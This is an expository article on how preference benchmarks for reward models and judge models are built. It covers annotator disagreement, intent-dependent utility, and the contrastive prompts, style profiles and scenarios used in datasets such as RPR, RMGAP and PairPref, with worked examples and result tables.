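# Contrastive prompts in preference benchmarks: making exactly one response the right answer

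## What a preference benchmark asks, and why an ordinary prompt rarely has one right answer

A preference benchmark tests whether a model picks the response a user would prefer from several ready-made responses to a prompt. Developers run these benchmarks mainly on models that score other models' output, because a language model trained on faulty scores learns to write whatever the scorer overrates. Many test questions pair a good response with a plainly worse one, which makes the right choice easy to defend. When all the responses are good, the prompt has to supply a reason to prefer one, and ordinary prompts seldom do. Some benchmark designers therefore write the prompt to fit the responses, adding enough detail about the user or the task to make one response the right answer.

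### Scorers and items

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for a response that people are likelier to prefer. Its training data are comparisons, in which people read two responses to one prompt and mark the better. The usual way to turn those marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If response A scores $r_A$ and response B scores $r_B$, the chance that a person picks A is

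$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for fitting language models to what people want, developers then train a language model to produce high-scoring responses.

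*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) sorts reward models into three types. A scalar reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces the score. An implicit reward model is a language model trained by direct preference optimization, which uses preference comparisons without a separate scorer. Its score for a response is how much that training raised the response's log-probability. A generative reward model is a language model that gives its assessment as text or as the probability of a particular word, such as "YES".

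The generative type overlaps with the judge model, a general language model instructed to score, compare or rank responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use a judge model. The evaluator can show it two answers and ask for a winner or a tie, ask it to grade a single answer, or give it a reference solution to grade against.

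Each test question, called an item, consists of a prompt, candidate responses and an answer key that marks one candidate as the intended response. The tested model scores or ranks the candidates rather than writing its own response. In the simplest measure, it earns a point each time it places the intended response above another candidate.

Those points are direct evidence about the scorer, but how well they predict the results of training with it is less settled than their wide use suggests. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduced a benchmark of six tasks, each on a different dimension of preference, and reported that its scores correlate strongly with how well language models perform after alignment training. Zhou and Li write that the quality of the reward model directly determines how effective alignment is. But they trained no language model against the reward models they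 ranked, and they cite earlier work suggesting that benchmark gains may not carry over to training.

### Worse responses and different responses

In an easy item from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks a multiple-choice question about the Federal Reserve buying bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model without chat training, offers "increasing the money supply" three times in slightly different combinations. Vicuna-13B, its chat-trained descendant, discusses interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as the judge model, picks Vicuna's answer, and few people would disagree. GPT-4 also calls that answer accurate, although it says interest rates go up and bond purchases normally push them down. An evaluator can choose the better response here without knowing who is asking, as with items that pair a dangerous reply with a safe one or a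 wrong sum with a right one.

Adding information about the user does little for such items. The test set Preference Bench attaches a written criterion to every pair of responses. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested models without the criterion, and the models still picked the marked response 80% to 95% of the time. Restoring the criterion raised no model's score by much more than two points.

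The same authors built a dataset of the opposite kind, called RPR for "reasonable preference reversal". In the sample they print, the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers vitamin C, manganese and dietary fiber, and traces the topping to Sam Panopoulos in Canada in the 1960s. The other covers sales, consumer choice and the supply chain for pizzerias. Both are competent, and both miss the requested format in the same way, since each is a single paragraph announcing what the essay will do. Nothing in the prompt favors nutrition over economics. If the user is a high school student finishing a project for a nutrition class, whose instructor expects credible facts and historical background, the nutritional response becomes the right one. If the student is instead preparing for a national business studies competition, the economic response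 does.

A scorer that must choose between two equally good answers has to base its choice on something other than their quality. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of very similar answers, then asked judge models to compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. Later judges may be more consistent than these 2023 models, but the problem comes from the item as much as from the judge.

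Most real requests fall between the bond question and the pineapple essay. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on responses that differ in how well they serve a particular user's stated needs. Without the user's profile, reward models still score 70% to 75%, above the 50% or so that might be expected, because much of what a user asks for (clear structure, practical advice, a constructive tone) is what nearly everyone likes. The paper attributes the remaining gap of more than 20 points to preferences that only the profile reveals.

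### How often people agree

People often disagree about which of two responses is better, which suggests that ordinary prompts don't settle the question. Pitis and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators on two-way preference questions at about 65%, where chance would give 50%. One of the two sources they cite is the documentation of *AlpacaEval*, an automatic evaluator of chat models. Its developers collected four crowd workers' choices on each of about 650 instructions and found that one worker matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer response reached 62.2% on the same test, so a good part of the workers' agreement may have come from a shared preference for longer responses.

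The rate of agreement between humans varies with the pairs being compared, the people judging them and how ties are treated. The other source, the paper by Zheng and colleagues, puts it at over 80% in its abstract, while Pitis and colleagues write in another passage that it can be "as low as" 65%.

Careless annotation explains only part of the low agreement, so better annotators would not eliminate it. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two large datasets that had previously released only combined labels. Annotators took opposite sides on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs on which every vote was a tie or a slight preference. They read samples of these disagreements and found that most came from differences in taste or from prompts with more than one valid reading, while a minority came from mistakes.

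Training a reward model on majority labels discards the minority's preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on HelpSteer2, where people rate responses from 1 to 5, and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 points where annotators agreed and 1.34 where some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. A language model trained on those scores is therefore pushed toward one response almost as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree.

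### Preference depends on an intent

Pitis and colleagues explain the disagreement with a distinction from Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). A value judgment is basic if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. Many preference questions, perhaps most, require a non-basic judgment. The better answer may depend on the user's education if the question is technical, on whether the user is a doctor if it is medical, and on where the user lives if it is about etiquette. An annotator who lacks these facts guesses them, and the reward model is trained on the resulting judgments.

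Hardly any judgment between two responses is basic in the strict sense, because some conceivable purpose would reverse it. In one experiment, Pitis and colleagues told models that the task was to collect examples of how an assistant should not respond, with higher ratings for poorer responses. Under that instruction, LLaMA's useless reply about the bonds beats Vicuna's. Such a purpose is very unusual, so a benchmark designer needs to know how much of the plausible range of purposes would reverse the verdict.

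The intent-utility model in the same paper makes that quantity explicit. It consists of a set of intents, a set of prompts, a set of responses, and a utility function $u(i, y)$ that gives the value of response $y$ to a user with intent $i$. Utility depends on the intent and the response, not directly on the prompt. A user writes a prompt $x$ that only partly specifies their intent. An annotator who sees only $x$ has to infer the intent, and the model represents the possibilities as a probability distribution $p(i \mid x)$. Given an intent, the annotator chooses between A and B by the Bradley-Terry formula, with $u(i,A) - u(i,B)$ in place of the difference in scores. Two annotators can therefore assign the same utilities, make no mistakes, and still disagree, because one pictured the nutrition class and the other the business competition.

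To value a response for the prompt as a whole, Pitis and colleagues average over the intents:

$$u(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,u(i,y)\,].$$

A small case with invented numbers shows what the average hides. Suppose 60% of the users who might plausibly have written a prompt favor A by 2 points, and the other 40% favor B by 2 points. The average lead of A is

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (-2) = 0.4.$$

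An answer key built on this average marks A as correct, although two in five users want B as strongly as the others want A. The votes in this example fit the agreement figures. If each annotator pictures one of these users at random and then chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, A receives about 58% of the votes, and two annotators agree only 51% of the time. If both annotators know which user wrote the prompt, they agree 79% of the time, even though no one's utilities have changed.

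The winning response can even depend on how preferences are combined. Suppose the 40% who prefer B favor it by 4 points instead of 2. B is then ahead by 0.4 points on average, but A still gets about 54% of the votes. Pitis and colleagues note that standard training on pairwise votes does not, in general, maximize expected utility. In this example, a benchmark designer could reasonably mark A as correct based on votes or B based on average utility.

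A narrow average lead can also come from strong disagreement, even though it looks the same as indifference. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators with strong, opposing preferences in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. Over large regions, the annotators' combined probability of preferring one option was near 0.5, and a reward model that assumed a single annotator could not represent their disagreement.

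### A working definition

Zhou and Li describe the goal of their prompts as making one response the "uniquely appropriate choice". They leave the phrase informal, but the intent-utility model allows a sharper version, offered here as a working definition: a response is uniquely appropriate for a prompt, among a given set of candidates, when it beats every other candidate by a clear margin under nearly every intent the prompt allows. In symbols, $y^*$ qualifies if the intents for which

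$$u(i,y^*) - u(i,y) \geq m \quad \text{for every other candidate } y$$

together carry a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ under $p(i \mid x)$, where $m$ is the required margin and $\varepsilon$ the share of exceptions the designer will tolerate.

The 60/40 case fails for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.4, however large the margins on either side. The bare request for a pineapple essay also fails if a fair number of users might want each version. The bond question passes because the people who collect bad answers are few enough to fall within $\varepsilon$. The margin matters too because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, readers still choose the weaker response 12% of the time when the other leads by 2 points. A designer who wants 95% of informed readers to agree with the answer key against a given rival needs a lead of about 3.

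The definition is relative to the candidates, so a near copy of the intended response ruins an item, while a better response that nobody included does no harm. Designers can't observe $p(i \mid x)$ or the utilities directly, so they estimate them by showing the item to people and counting how many choose the same response.

### Contrastive prompts

A designer can repair an item that fails the definition in two ways. The first is to replace the candidates until one is better for nearly everybody, but the item then resembles the bond question and no longer tests differing preferences. The second is to keep the candidates and narrow the range of intents by adding context to the request, such as a stated criterion, a scenario or a user profile. A contrastive prompt is written in this second way for a particular set of candidates, so that one of them fits and the others do not.

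Adding the context also separates two errors that an ordinary prompt mixes together. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in utility between two responses in the user's actual context $c$, let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the scorer's estimate of it, and let $\hat\Delta_{\hat c}$ be the estimate the scorer makes after guessing some context $\hat c$. Pitis and colleagues show that the total error is at most

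$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The term $|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c|$ is the error that remains when the scorer knows the context, and $|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$ is the error from guessing the wrong context. A prompt that states the context leaves little to guess, so a wrong choice suggests that the scorer mishandled the context. The first error can be large. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests reward models on pairs selected to be fully decidable once the user's values and style preferences are known, and the best accuracy was 75% when the models had all of that information.

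Three benchmarks build on this construction in different ways. RPR pairs two responses to one request with two contexts, each of which makes a different response the better one. RMGAP has four responses that differ in style, from a terse legal definition of armed robbery to a chatty explanation for teenagers, and a separate prompt to suit each. PairPref (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) keeps a remembered preference, a request and four replies fixed and changes only the situation. For example, a lover of very spicy food should get the hottest dish when eating alone, but a milder one when sharing the bowl with someone who already has hiccups from the table sauce.

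## Producing candidate responses that differ in the right way

A contrastive prompt can make a response the right answer only if that response has something the other candidates lack and some user would want. The candidates must also be about equally good in other respects, or the best one will win under every reasonable prompt. Skillful prompt writing cannot make up for candidates that fail either condition.

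Some simple algebra connects the two conditions. Take two responses, A and B, and write one prompt for each. Let $g_A$ be the advantage in utility that A has over B because it suits its own prompt, and let $g_B$ be the advantage B has under the prompt for B. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which A is better in general, whoever is asking. If $m$ is the margin in the working definition of a uniquely appropriate response, A wins its prompt clearly when $g_A + \delta \geq m$, and B wins its own when $g_B - \delta \geq m$. Both hold only if

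$$m - g_A \;\leq\; \delta \;\leq\; g_B - m.$$

When the candidates are nearly alike, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are small. If they add up to less than $2m$, no value of $\delta$ satisfies the inequality, so no pair of prompts can separate the responses. When the candidates differ a lot in quality, $\delta$ falls outside the range that the inequality allows. Suppose the margin is 3 points and each response gains 4 points from suiting its prompt. The responses can then differ in general quality by at most 1 point. If A is better by 5 points, it leads by 9 under its own prompt and still leads by 1 under the prompt for B.

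### Varying the style

RMGAP changes how a response is written and tries to keep what it says roughly constant. Zhou and Li began with 5,551 prompts from seven existing datasets and removed duplicates, which contributed to a final list of 3,371. They also discarded prompts containing phrases such as "you are" or "imagine", since a prompt that assigns a role may already favor one style. For each remaining prompt, a language model writes responses to order, following a style profile that sets a level from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

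- formality, from casual to highly formal
- conciseness, from terse to verbose
- technicality, from layman's terms to highly specialized ones
- objectivity, from highly subjective to strictly objective
- structural coherence, from fragmented to rigorous

These levels allow $5^5 = 3{,}125$ profiles, and Zhou and Li choose four for each prompt by farthest-point sampling, which starts with one profile and repeatedly adds the profile farthest from its nearest neighbor among those already chosen. They use Manhattan distance, which is the number of levels separating two profiles on each dimension, summed over the five dimensions. It ranges from 0 to 20, and the stated minimum between any two profiles is 8. Two profiles drawn at random are 8 apart on average, so the minimum excludes closer-than-average pairs without requiring extreme contrasts.

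The one item that Zhou and Li print in full has four explanations of armed robbery, written to these profiles:

| Profile | Formality | Conciseness | Technicality | Objectivity | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | highly formal (5) | terse (1) | semi-technical (3) | strictly objective (5) | loose (2) |
| 2 | casual (1) | verbose (5) | layman (1) | highly subjective (1) | rigorous (5) |
| 3 | informal (2) | moderate (3) | layman (1) | subjective (2) | fragmented (1) |
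| 4 | highly formal (5) | verbose (5) | layman (1) | balanced (3) | rigorous (5) |

Subtracting the levels gives the distances:

| Pair | Formality | Conciseness | Technicality | Objectivity | Structure | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
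| 3 and 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Profiles 2 and 4 share the same level on three of the five dimensions and are only 6 apart, which is below the stated minimum. Profile 3 is also hard to explain, because it is 8 from profile 2, and farthest-point sampling could have found a profile at least 11 from both 1 and 2. One item isn't enough to tell how common such departures are among the other 1,096.

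In this item, the distances are also a poor guide to how different the texts look, because they compare the instructions given to the generator, which it did not follow evenly. Profiles 2 and 4 break the rule, yet their responses are easy to tell apart. The casual one includes "you know" and describes someone waving a gun in a bank, while the formal one describes a person "unlawfully depriving another person of their property". Profiles 2 and 3 satisfy the rule, but their responses both explain that armed robbery is "basically when someone uses a weapon" and call it "super serious". The main difference is that one is longer and gives more examples. Half of the distance between profiles 2 and 3 comes from structure, since one asks for a rigorous response and the other for a fragmented one, but the response that was supposed to be fragmented is a paragraph of three ordinary sentences.

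On average, the generators followed the conciseness instruction. Responses written to a terse profile average 528 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 1,117 for a verbose profile. But longer responses can also include more content. For example, the formal explanation of armed robbery discusses how penalties vary between jurisdictions, while the terse one omits penalties. The instruction to convey the same essential information therefore keeps the content similar but not identical, so a user could prefer one response for its extra material as much as for its tone.

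### Keeping the candidates correct but distinct

Zhou and Li used seven generator models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, to avoid depending on the tendencies of one. A fixed rule picks a model for each record, with another as a fallback if the first returns nothing. This rule suggests that one model writes all four responses to a prompt. If so, differences in skill between models can't make one response better than the rest.

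The math and code items get an additional check for correctness, because a user who wants a chatty explanation still wants the right answer, and a chatty response with a wrong answer would make the item invalid. A program extracts the final answer to each math problem and uses symbolic algebra to test whether it is equivalent to the reference. It also runs each piece of code against the task's unit tests.

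Safety prompts carry the opposite risk, that the candidate responses will be too alike. Models tend to refuse harmful requests in standard phrases, which gives a user little basis for choosing among four refusals. Zhou and Li therefore use harmless questions that merely look dangerous, such as a request to define armed robbery, and drop any item in which a response contains a stock refusal. Of 1,381 candidate safety prompts, 222 became items, the lowest rate of any category, compared with 397 of 849 for chat.

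Similarity between candidates may also explain some of the results on math and code. The best scalar reward model reaches 65.9% pairwise accuracy (the share of two-way comparisons in which the intended response scores higher) on reasoning items, compared with about 73% on chat and safety items. Zhou and Li suggest that derivations and code leave less room for stylistic variation, so the candidates differ only slightly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model asked to rank all four responses at once, scores almost as well on reasoning (70.6%) as on chat (72.2%). The reasoning candidates must therefore contain differences that a capable model can detect, and at least part of the smaller model's difficulty comes from its own limitations.

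### Varying the substance

RPR starts from the preference and works back to the responses. Pitis and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and kept the roughly 42,000 that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, a program drew seven categories at random from a list of 40, such as "Historical Accuracy" and "Economic Feasibility". To keep the dataset varied, it dropped the category that earlier samples had used most, and GPT-4 Turbo received the remaining six.

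GPT-4 Turbo first chooses two categories and writes a specific criterion in each. "Provides a detailed response" is too superficial, while "Elaborates by using a specific example" is acceptable. Each criterion must also be one that a fair number of reasonable people would adopt, which rules out artificial reversals such as a request for bad examples. The model then writes one response to satisfy each criterion. In the pineapple pair, it wrote one response for the criterion about nutrition and history and the other for the criterion about economic impact.

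The instructions call for "orthogonal" criteria, ones that concern separate qualities, and warn against direct opposites. Brevity and detail, for instance, lie on one scale, so a response could satisfy one only by failing the other. A scorer could then handle both contexts by measuring length and working out which end of the scale the user favored. With orthogonal criteria, a scorer has to recognize two different qualities, and neither response has to be bad at anything. For example, the nutritional essay leaves out the economic case for pineapple but doesn't argue against it.

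Because the criteria are independent, satisfying one no longer guarantees failing the other. A single essay could cover both vitamins and sales and please both students. GPT-4 Turbo therefore has to leave out of each response what the other user wants, while keeping both responses at a level reasonable people would call high quality. In the algebra above, any economics in the nutritional essay reduces $g_B$. The boundary between orthogonal and opposite criteria is also blurry. The instructions offer "Clarity and Conciseness" and "Completeness and Accuracy" as an acceptable pair, although a more complete response is usually longer.

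RMGAP instead makes the contrast large. In its armed-robbery item, Profiles 1 and 2 are at opposite ends of formality, conciseness and objectivity, so a response that suits one user is clearly wrong for the other. However, much of this contrast is in surface style, whereas RPR's responses usually differ in substance, and a reader has to understand the text to notice the difference.

Pitis and colleagues also try to make the two responses read as if different models wrote them. GPT-4 Turbo picks an additional criterion for each response from the categories it has not used. This makes the texts more varied, but it also introduces differences that the stated criterion does not cover. For example, an added touch of humor may make one response appeal to almost everyone, which moves $\delta$ away from zero.

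### Keeping general quality out of the choice

When the responses differ in general quality, as they do on Preference Bench, a scorer can find the intended one without considering the user. On RPR, the nine models that Pitis and colleagues tested picked the intended response only 49% to 52% of the time without a criterion, so general quality does not predict the intended response across the dataset as a whole. Individual pairs could still be unbalanced, because the result would be the same if A were much better in half the pairs and B much better in the other half.

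Another approach is to match the candidates on everything that can be checked objectively. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to build WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty models each wrote five responses to every writing task, for up to 100 candidates per task. Automated screening removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt.

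Trained annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and there was no remaining confounding factor, such as a large difference in length.

The preferred and rejected texts are only loosely matched on length. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, and in Chinese they average 1,874 and 1,458. A few very long texts account for much of the gap, since the medians are closer, at about 962 and 792 words in English and 1,341 and 1,219 in Chinese. Some plain defects may also remain. The detailed scoring guide allows a score of 1 for a text in the wrong language or with awkward wording, and the rejected Chinese texts average 1.1.

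Even so, the matching appears to have removed much of what reward models rely on. Ying and colleagues report that four scalar reward models average 52.7% on these pairs, and compare this with accuracy of about 95% on the objective tasks of RewardBench, a widely used test set. They conclude that reward models have mostly learned to detect errors. But the two tests differ in subject matter as well as matching, and creative writing may be hard to judge for other reasons. One of the four models was built for mathematics. The printed English results for that model and one other are identical in all but one genre, which suggests a copying error, though correcting it would probably move the average by only a point or two.

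The best generative model, which writes out its reasoning before judging, reaches 81.8% in English, so the pairs contain a difference that a model can learn to recognize. But the difference is in quality. The preferred English texts average 2.9 on the creative scale and the rejected ones 1.6, so one text is meant to be better for readers in general. For a contrastive benchmark, designers would also have to match the texts on creative quality and let them differ on something users disagree about.

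The preference being tested determines which features a designer can match across the two responses. If the user's preference concerns economics or nutrition, both responses can be the same length. RMGAP can't equalize length without removing conciseness from its style profiles, because for a user who wants a short answer, length is part of the preference.

### Giving each reply a role

PairPref assigns the difference between its candidates in advance. For each remembered preference, Lu and colleagues use GPT-5.5 to write the request, the two situations and then four replies, each with a set role:

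- one follows the preference fully
- one departs from it and acknowledges doing so
- one departs from it without saying so
- one answers an unrelated task

In the noodle-restaurant example, the reply that follows the preference recommends Sichuan hot pot with extra bird's-eye chilies at the highest heat. The reply meant to acknowledge departing from the preference suggests a lighter hot pot at medium heat, and the one that departs without acknowledging it suggests a mild beef noodle soup. The off-task reply recommends checking whether the restaurant still delivers.

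Only the hottest dish is correct when the user eats alone, but when someone with hiccups shares the bowl, either of the two replies that depart from the user's preference is correct. Lu and colleagues included both replies to separate what a reply recommends from whether it mentions the preference, so the two don't need to recommend different actions. Their example shows how hard it is to vary one without the other. The dishes differ noticeably in heat, while the acknowledgment is only a remark about letting the broth carry the flavor "in another lane", which is easy to miss. A careful reader might choose the mild soup over the medium hot pot for the sake of the person with hiccups, but the answer key accepts both, so the item doesn't test that choice.

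The off-task reply is wrong in both situations. It is included to detect models that avoid the chilies without helping the user. However, a model can often rule it out from the request alone, which leaves three serious candidates.

An older benchmark, LLMBar, made the off-task response much harder to dismiss. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced this test of judge models in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. For part of it, they searched a dataset for an instruction similar to the original but asking for something different, and used the response to that instruction as the rejected candidate. To take an invented example, a request for three facts about Portugal might be paired with a fluent list of three facts about Spain. They had a weaker model write the response to the original instruction, so the rejected candidate was often more polished.

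The wrong response, a list of facts about Spain, is deliberately better written than the correct one about Portugal, so a judge model that favors polish will choose it unless it also checks the instruction. The better writing does not make the correct answer debatable, because answering the wrong question is such a serious fault. The item also does not test differing preferences, since hardly anyone who asked about Portugal would want the list about Spain.

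## Writing a prompt that singles out one response

Once the candidates exist, each one needs a prompt under which it beats the others. The prompt can state the preference or describe a user whose needs imply it. Stating the preference leaves less room for misunderstanding but also gives the scorer less to infer. RPR uses both kinds of prompt with the same pairs of responses, so it directly measures how much worse scorers do when they have to infer the preference.

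### Reverse prompt generation

In RMGAP, a language model writes each prompt to suit a finished response, a step that Zhou and Li call reverse prompt generation. The model receives the original prompt, all four responses and the number of the target response. It then writes one user prompt according to three rules:

- describe a specific scenario, task or persona for which the target is "the only logical fit", without style labels such as "formal" or "concise"
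- include enough realistic detail to create a strong but implicit preference
- keep to the intent of the original prompt

The model writing a prompt needs to see the other responses because a prompt can suit its target without excluding them. For instance, a request to explain armed robbery in plain words suits both casual explanations in the example item printed in RMGAP. A model that sees both texts can add a detail that only one satisfies. However, the instructions cover one target at a time, so the model doesn't see the prompts for the other three responses. Nothing at this stage prevents two prompts from describing nearly the same user.

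The writer doesn't see the style profiles either. In the armed-robbery item, Profile 4 called for layman's terms, but the text reads like a legal reference work, so its prompt requests a legal analysis. Fitting the prompt to the text corrects for a generator that didn't follow all of its instructions. But the style levels then no longer determine which response is right, so a score on this item is weak evidence of whether a model recognizes a layman's vocabulary.

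The paper is inconsistent about how openly the prompts should express a style. In the main text, Zhou and Li write that they "explicitly target" the style of one response, but the instructions to the writer forbid naming it. Following the instructions produces a harder test, because the scorer has to work out what someone drafting a court document would want, for example, instead of checking each response against the words "formal" and "terse".

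### Four prompts for armed robbery

The prompt for the terse legal response comes from a user who is "preparing legal documentation for a criminal case" and needs "a precise, objective definition" in standard legal terminology. The legal setting rules out the two casual explanations. Of the two formal responses, the word "definition" favors the terse one, since it suits two sentences better than a long paragraph. But it favors it only weakly, because the longer response lists the elements of the offense, which someone drafting legal documents might want.

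The phrase "precise, objective" also comes close to breaking the rule against naming a style. "Objective" is the name of the fourth level on RMGAP's objectivity scale, and the instructions for generating responses define formal writing as "polished, precise". Matching these words to the tone of each response can therefore help a scorer pick the right one.

In the prompt for the long casual response, the user is preparing a community safety workshop for teenagers. The audience rules out both formal responses. The short casual response would also be easy for teenagers to follow, so the prompt asks for "all the key details" and for examples they can relate to, which only the long one supplies. This prompt too names a style, asking for a "conversational tone".

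That prompt also asks about the potential consequences of the crime, and the casual response, as printed, mentions none. Only the long formal response refers to prison sentences. The casual one is still the best fit overall, but a scorer that checks the request point by point would have good reason to mark it down. A detail added for realism can count against the intended response unless the writer checks that the response covers it.

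The prompt for the short casual response begins with "Hey" and asks for an explanation for someone who has never heard of armed robbery, "just the basics, no legal jargon". "Just the basics" excludes the longer casual response, and "no legal jargon" excludes the formal ones. The prompt states the desired length and vocabulary almost directly, without a scenario that gives the user an occupation, audience or purpose.

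The last prompt asks for "a detailed legal analysis" covering the elements of the crime, the typical methods of offenders and the justification for severe penalties across jurisdictions. "Detailed" is another name from the style scales, where it is the fourth level of conciseness. But the prompt singles out the long formal response mainly by topic. No other response mentions jurisdictions or penalties, so a scorer can identify it by subject matter and ignore the style.

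Only two of the four prompts describe a situation, and all four address style fairly directly. Judge models later rate each prompt from 1 to 10 on how effectively it favors its response. Zhou and Li require an average of at least 7 across the four prompts, and similar averages for two other qualities. Ratings of 4, 8, 8 and 8 would pass, so an item can contain one prompt that barely separates its response from the rest.

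### Stating a criterion and implying it

The RPR Criteria version of the dataset adds a single sentence of context about what matters. For the economic pineapple essay, the criterion is "Considers the economic impact of pineapple on pizza on the food industry". RPR Scenarios replaces that sentence with a description of the user's circumstances and keeps the same request and two responses.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the scenarios after reading the criterion, the request and both responses. It first chose a type of situation, such as professional, educational or recreational. It then described, in at most 100 words, a situation in which someone might plausibly send the request and care about the criterion. The scenario could not mention the criterion, and the model had to critique and revise its draft with particular attention to that rule.

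The printed sample follows the rule only loosely. One criterion requires verified nutritional facts and historical data, and in the matching scenario a student wants an argument "backed by credible nutritional information and historical context". The nutrition class alone would have implied the need for nutritional facts, but perhaps not for history, which may be why the model stated that need explicitly. If many scenarios are this explicit, RPR underestimates how much harder scoring becomes when users don't state their preferences.

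Pitis and colleagues tested both versions on models released in 2023 and 2024. The figures show how often each model, given the context, agreed with the answer key on 1,000 pairs of responses that none of them had seen in training:

| Scorer | Criterion | Scenario | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 11.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 15.3 |
| UltraRM 13B | 87.6% | 77.3% | 10.3 |
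| Mistral RM 7B | 86.7% | 74.9% | 11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.0% | 74.5% | 10.5 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 79.9% | 67.5% | 12.4 |
| People, on 100 samples each | 97.0% | 95.0% | 2.0 |

The human scores suggest that the scenarios do convey the preference, since people lost only 2 points, which is within the sampling error for 100 judgments. But the judges were Pitis and colleagues. Although they didn't see the key, they knew how the dataset worked and what kind of difference to look for, so ordinary readers might do worse.

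GPT-4 Turbo's drop of 15.3 points probably overstates its difficulty with scenarios. It rated each response separately with a whole number from 1 to 10, and a program settled ties at random, so each tied pair counts as half right on average. Even if GPT-4 Turbo never rated the wrong response higher, ties on about half the pairs would produce its score of 74.8%. But ties can't explain the whole pattern, because Llama 3 70B Instruct lost 11.4 points even though the researchers averaged its possible ratings, weighted by probability, which makes exact ties rare.

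Training closes most of the gap between scenarios and criteria. Pitis and colleagues trained Mistral RM further on about 34,000 samples, most of them from RPR, and its agreement on scenarios rose from 74.9% to 96.2%, about 2 points below its 98.5% on criteria. The same training raised the agreement of a much smaller reward model, based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, from 65.5% to 90.9% on scenarios, so the scenarios must contain enough information for even a small model to identify the intended response.

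Some of that gain could come from learning GPT-4 Turbo's writing habits, because it wrote both the training and test scenarios. But when the researchers trained Mistral RM on other data with stated preferences and left out RPR, it still reached 86.1% on the RPR scenarios, so about half of the improvement transfers from data built in a different way. The remaining 10 points could reflect either practice at reading scenarios or familiarity with this dataset.

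A model may not follow even an explicit instruction. In a separate test, Pitis and colleagues took ordinary pairs from Preference Bench and added a criterion that responses should be nonsensical and ratings random. A scorer that followed it would match the dataset's original choice 50% of the time, but Mistral RM matched it 80.8% of the time. When instructed to reward bad examples, Llama 3 8B Instruct still picked the originally preferred response in 86.5% of pairs, compared with 88.3% when it had no criterion. The models' training data probably contained few criteria this odd, so the test is better evidence of how strongly default preferences persist than of how the models behave in everyday use.

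Models from 2025 also make many errors on RMGAP's prompts, which mix scenarios with more direct requests. The best reward model that Zhou and Li tested reaches a pairwise accuracy of 70.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to rank all four responses at once, reaches 67.8%. Both are below the 81.1% that Llama 3 70B Instruct achieved on RPR's scenarios in 2024. The gap doesn't show that newer models are worse at inferring preferences, because RMGAP's responses differ mainly in style, and some of its prompts, like the one about the teenagers' workshop, fit the intended response imperfectly.

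### Describing the user instead of the request

A user profile describes a person's general tastes, so it can accompany any number of requests. To create profiles, Pitis and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 20 RPR pairs, each with a randomly assigned winner, and asked it to describe a user who would have made those choices. They repeated this to get 20 profiles, then had GPT-4 Turbo use each one to judge 40 pairs, with the responses in both orders. They dropped four profiles because the verdicts changed too often with the order. From the rest they chose five whose verdicts differed from one another on at least a fifth of the pairs, and had GPT-4 Turbo label the whole test set according to each profile.

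Nobody wrote these profiles with a particular pair of responses in mind, so they are not contrastive prompts. Profile 3, for example, describes a user who prefers creative, narrative treatments to a plain recitation of facts. That gives no obvious reason to choose between an essay about vitamins and one about supply chains. GPT-4 Turbo still had to choose one, and its choice was counted as correct.

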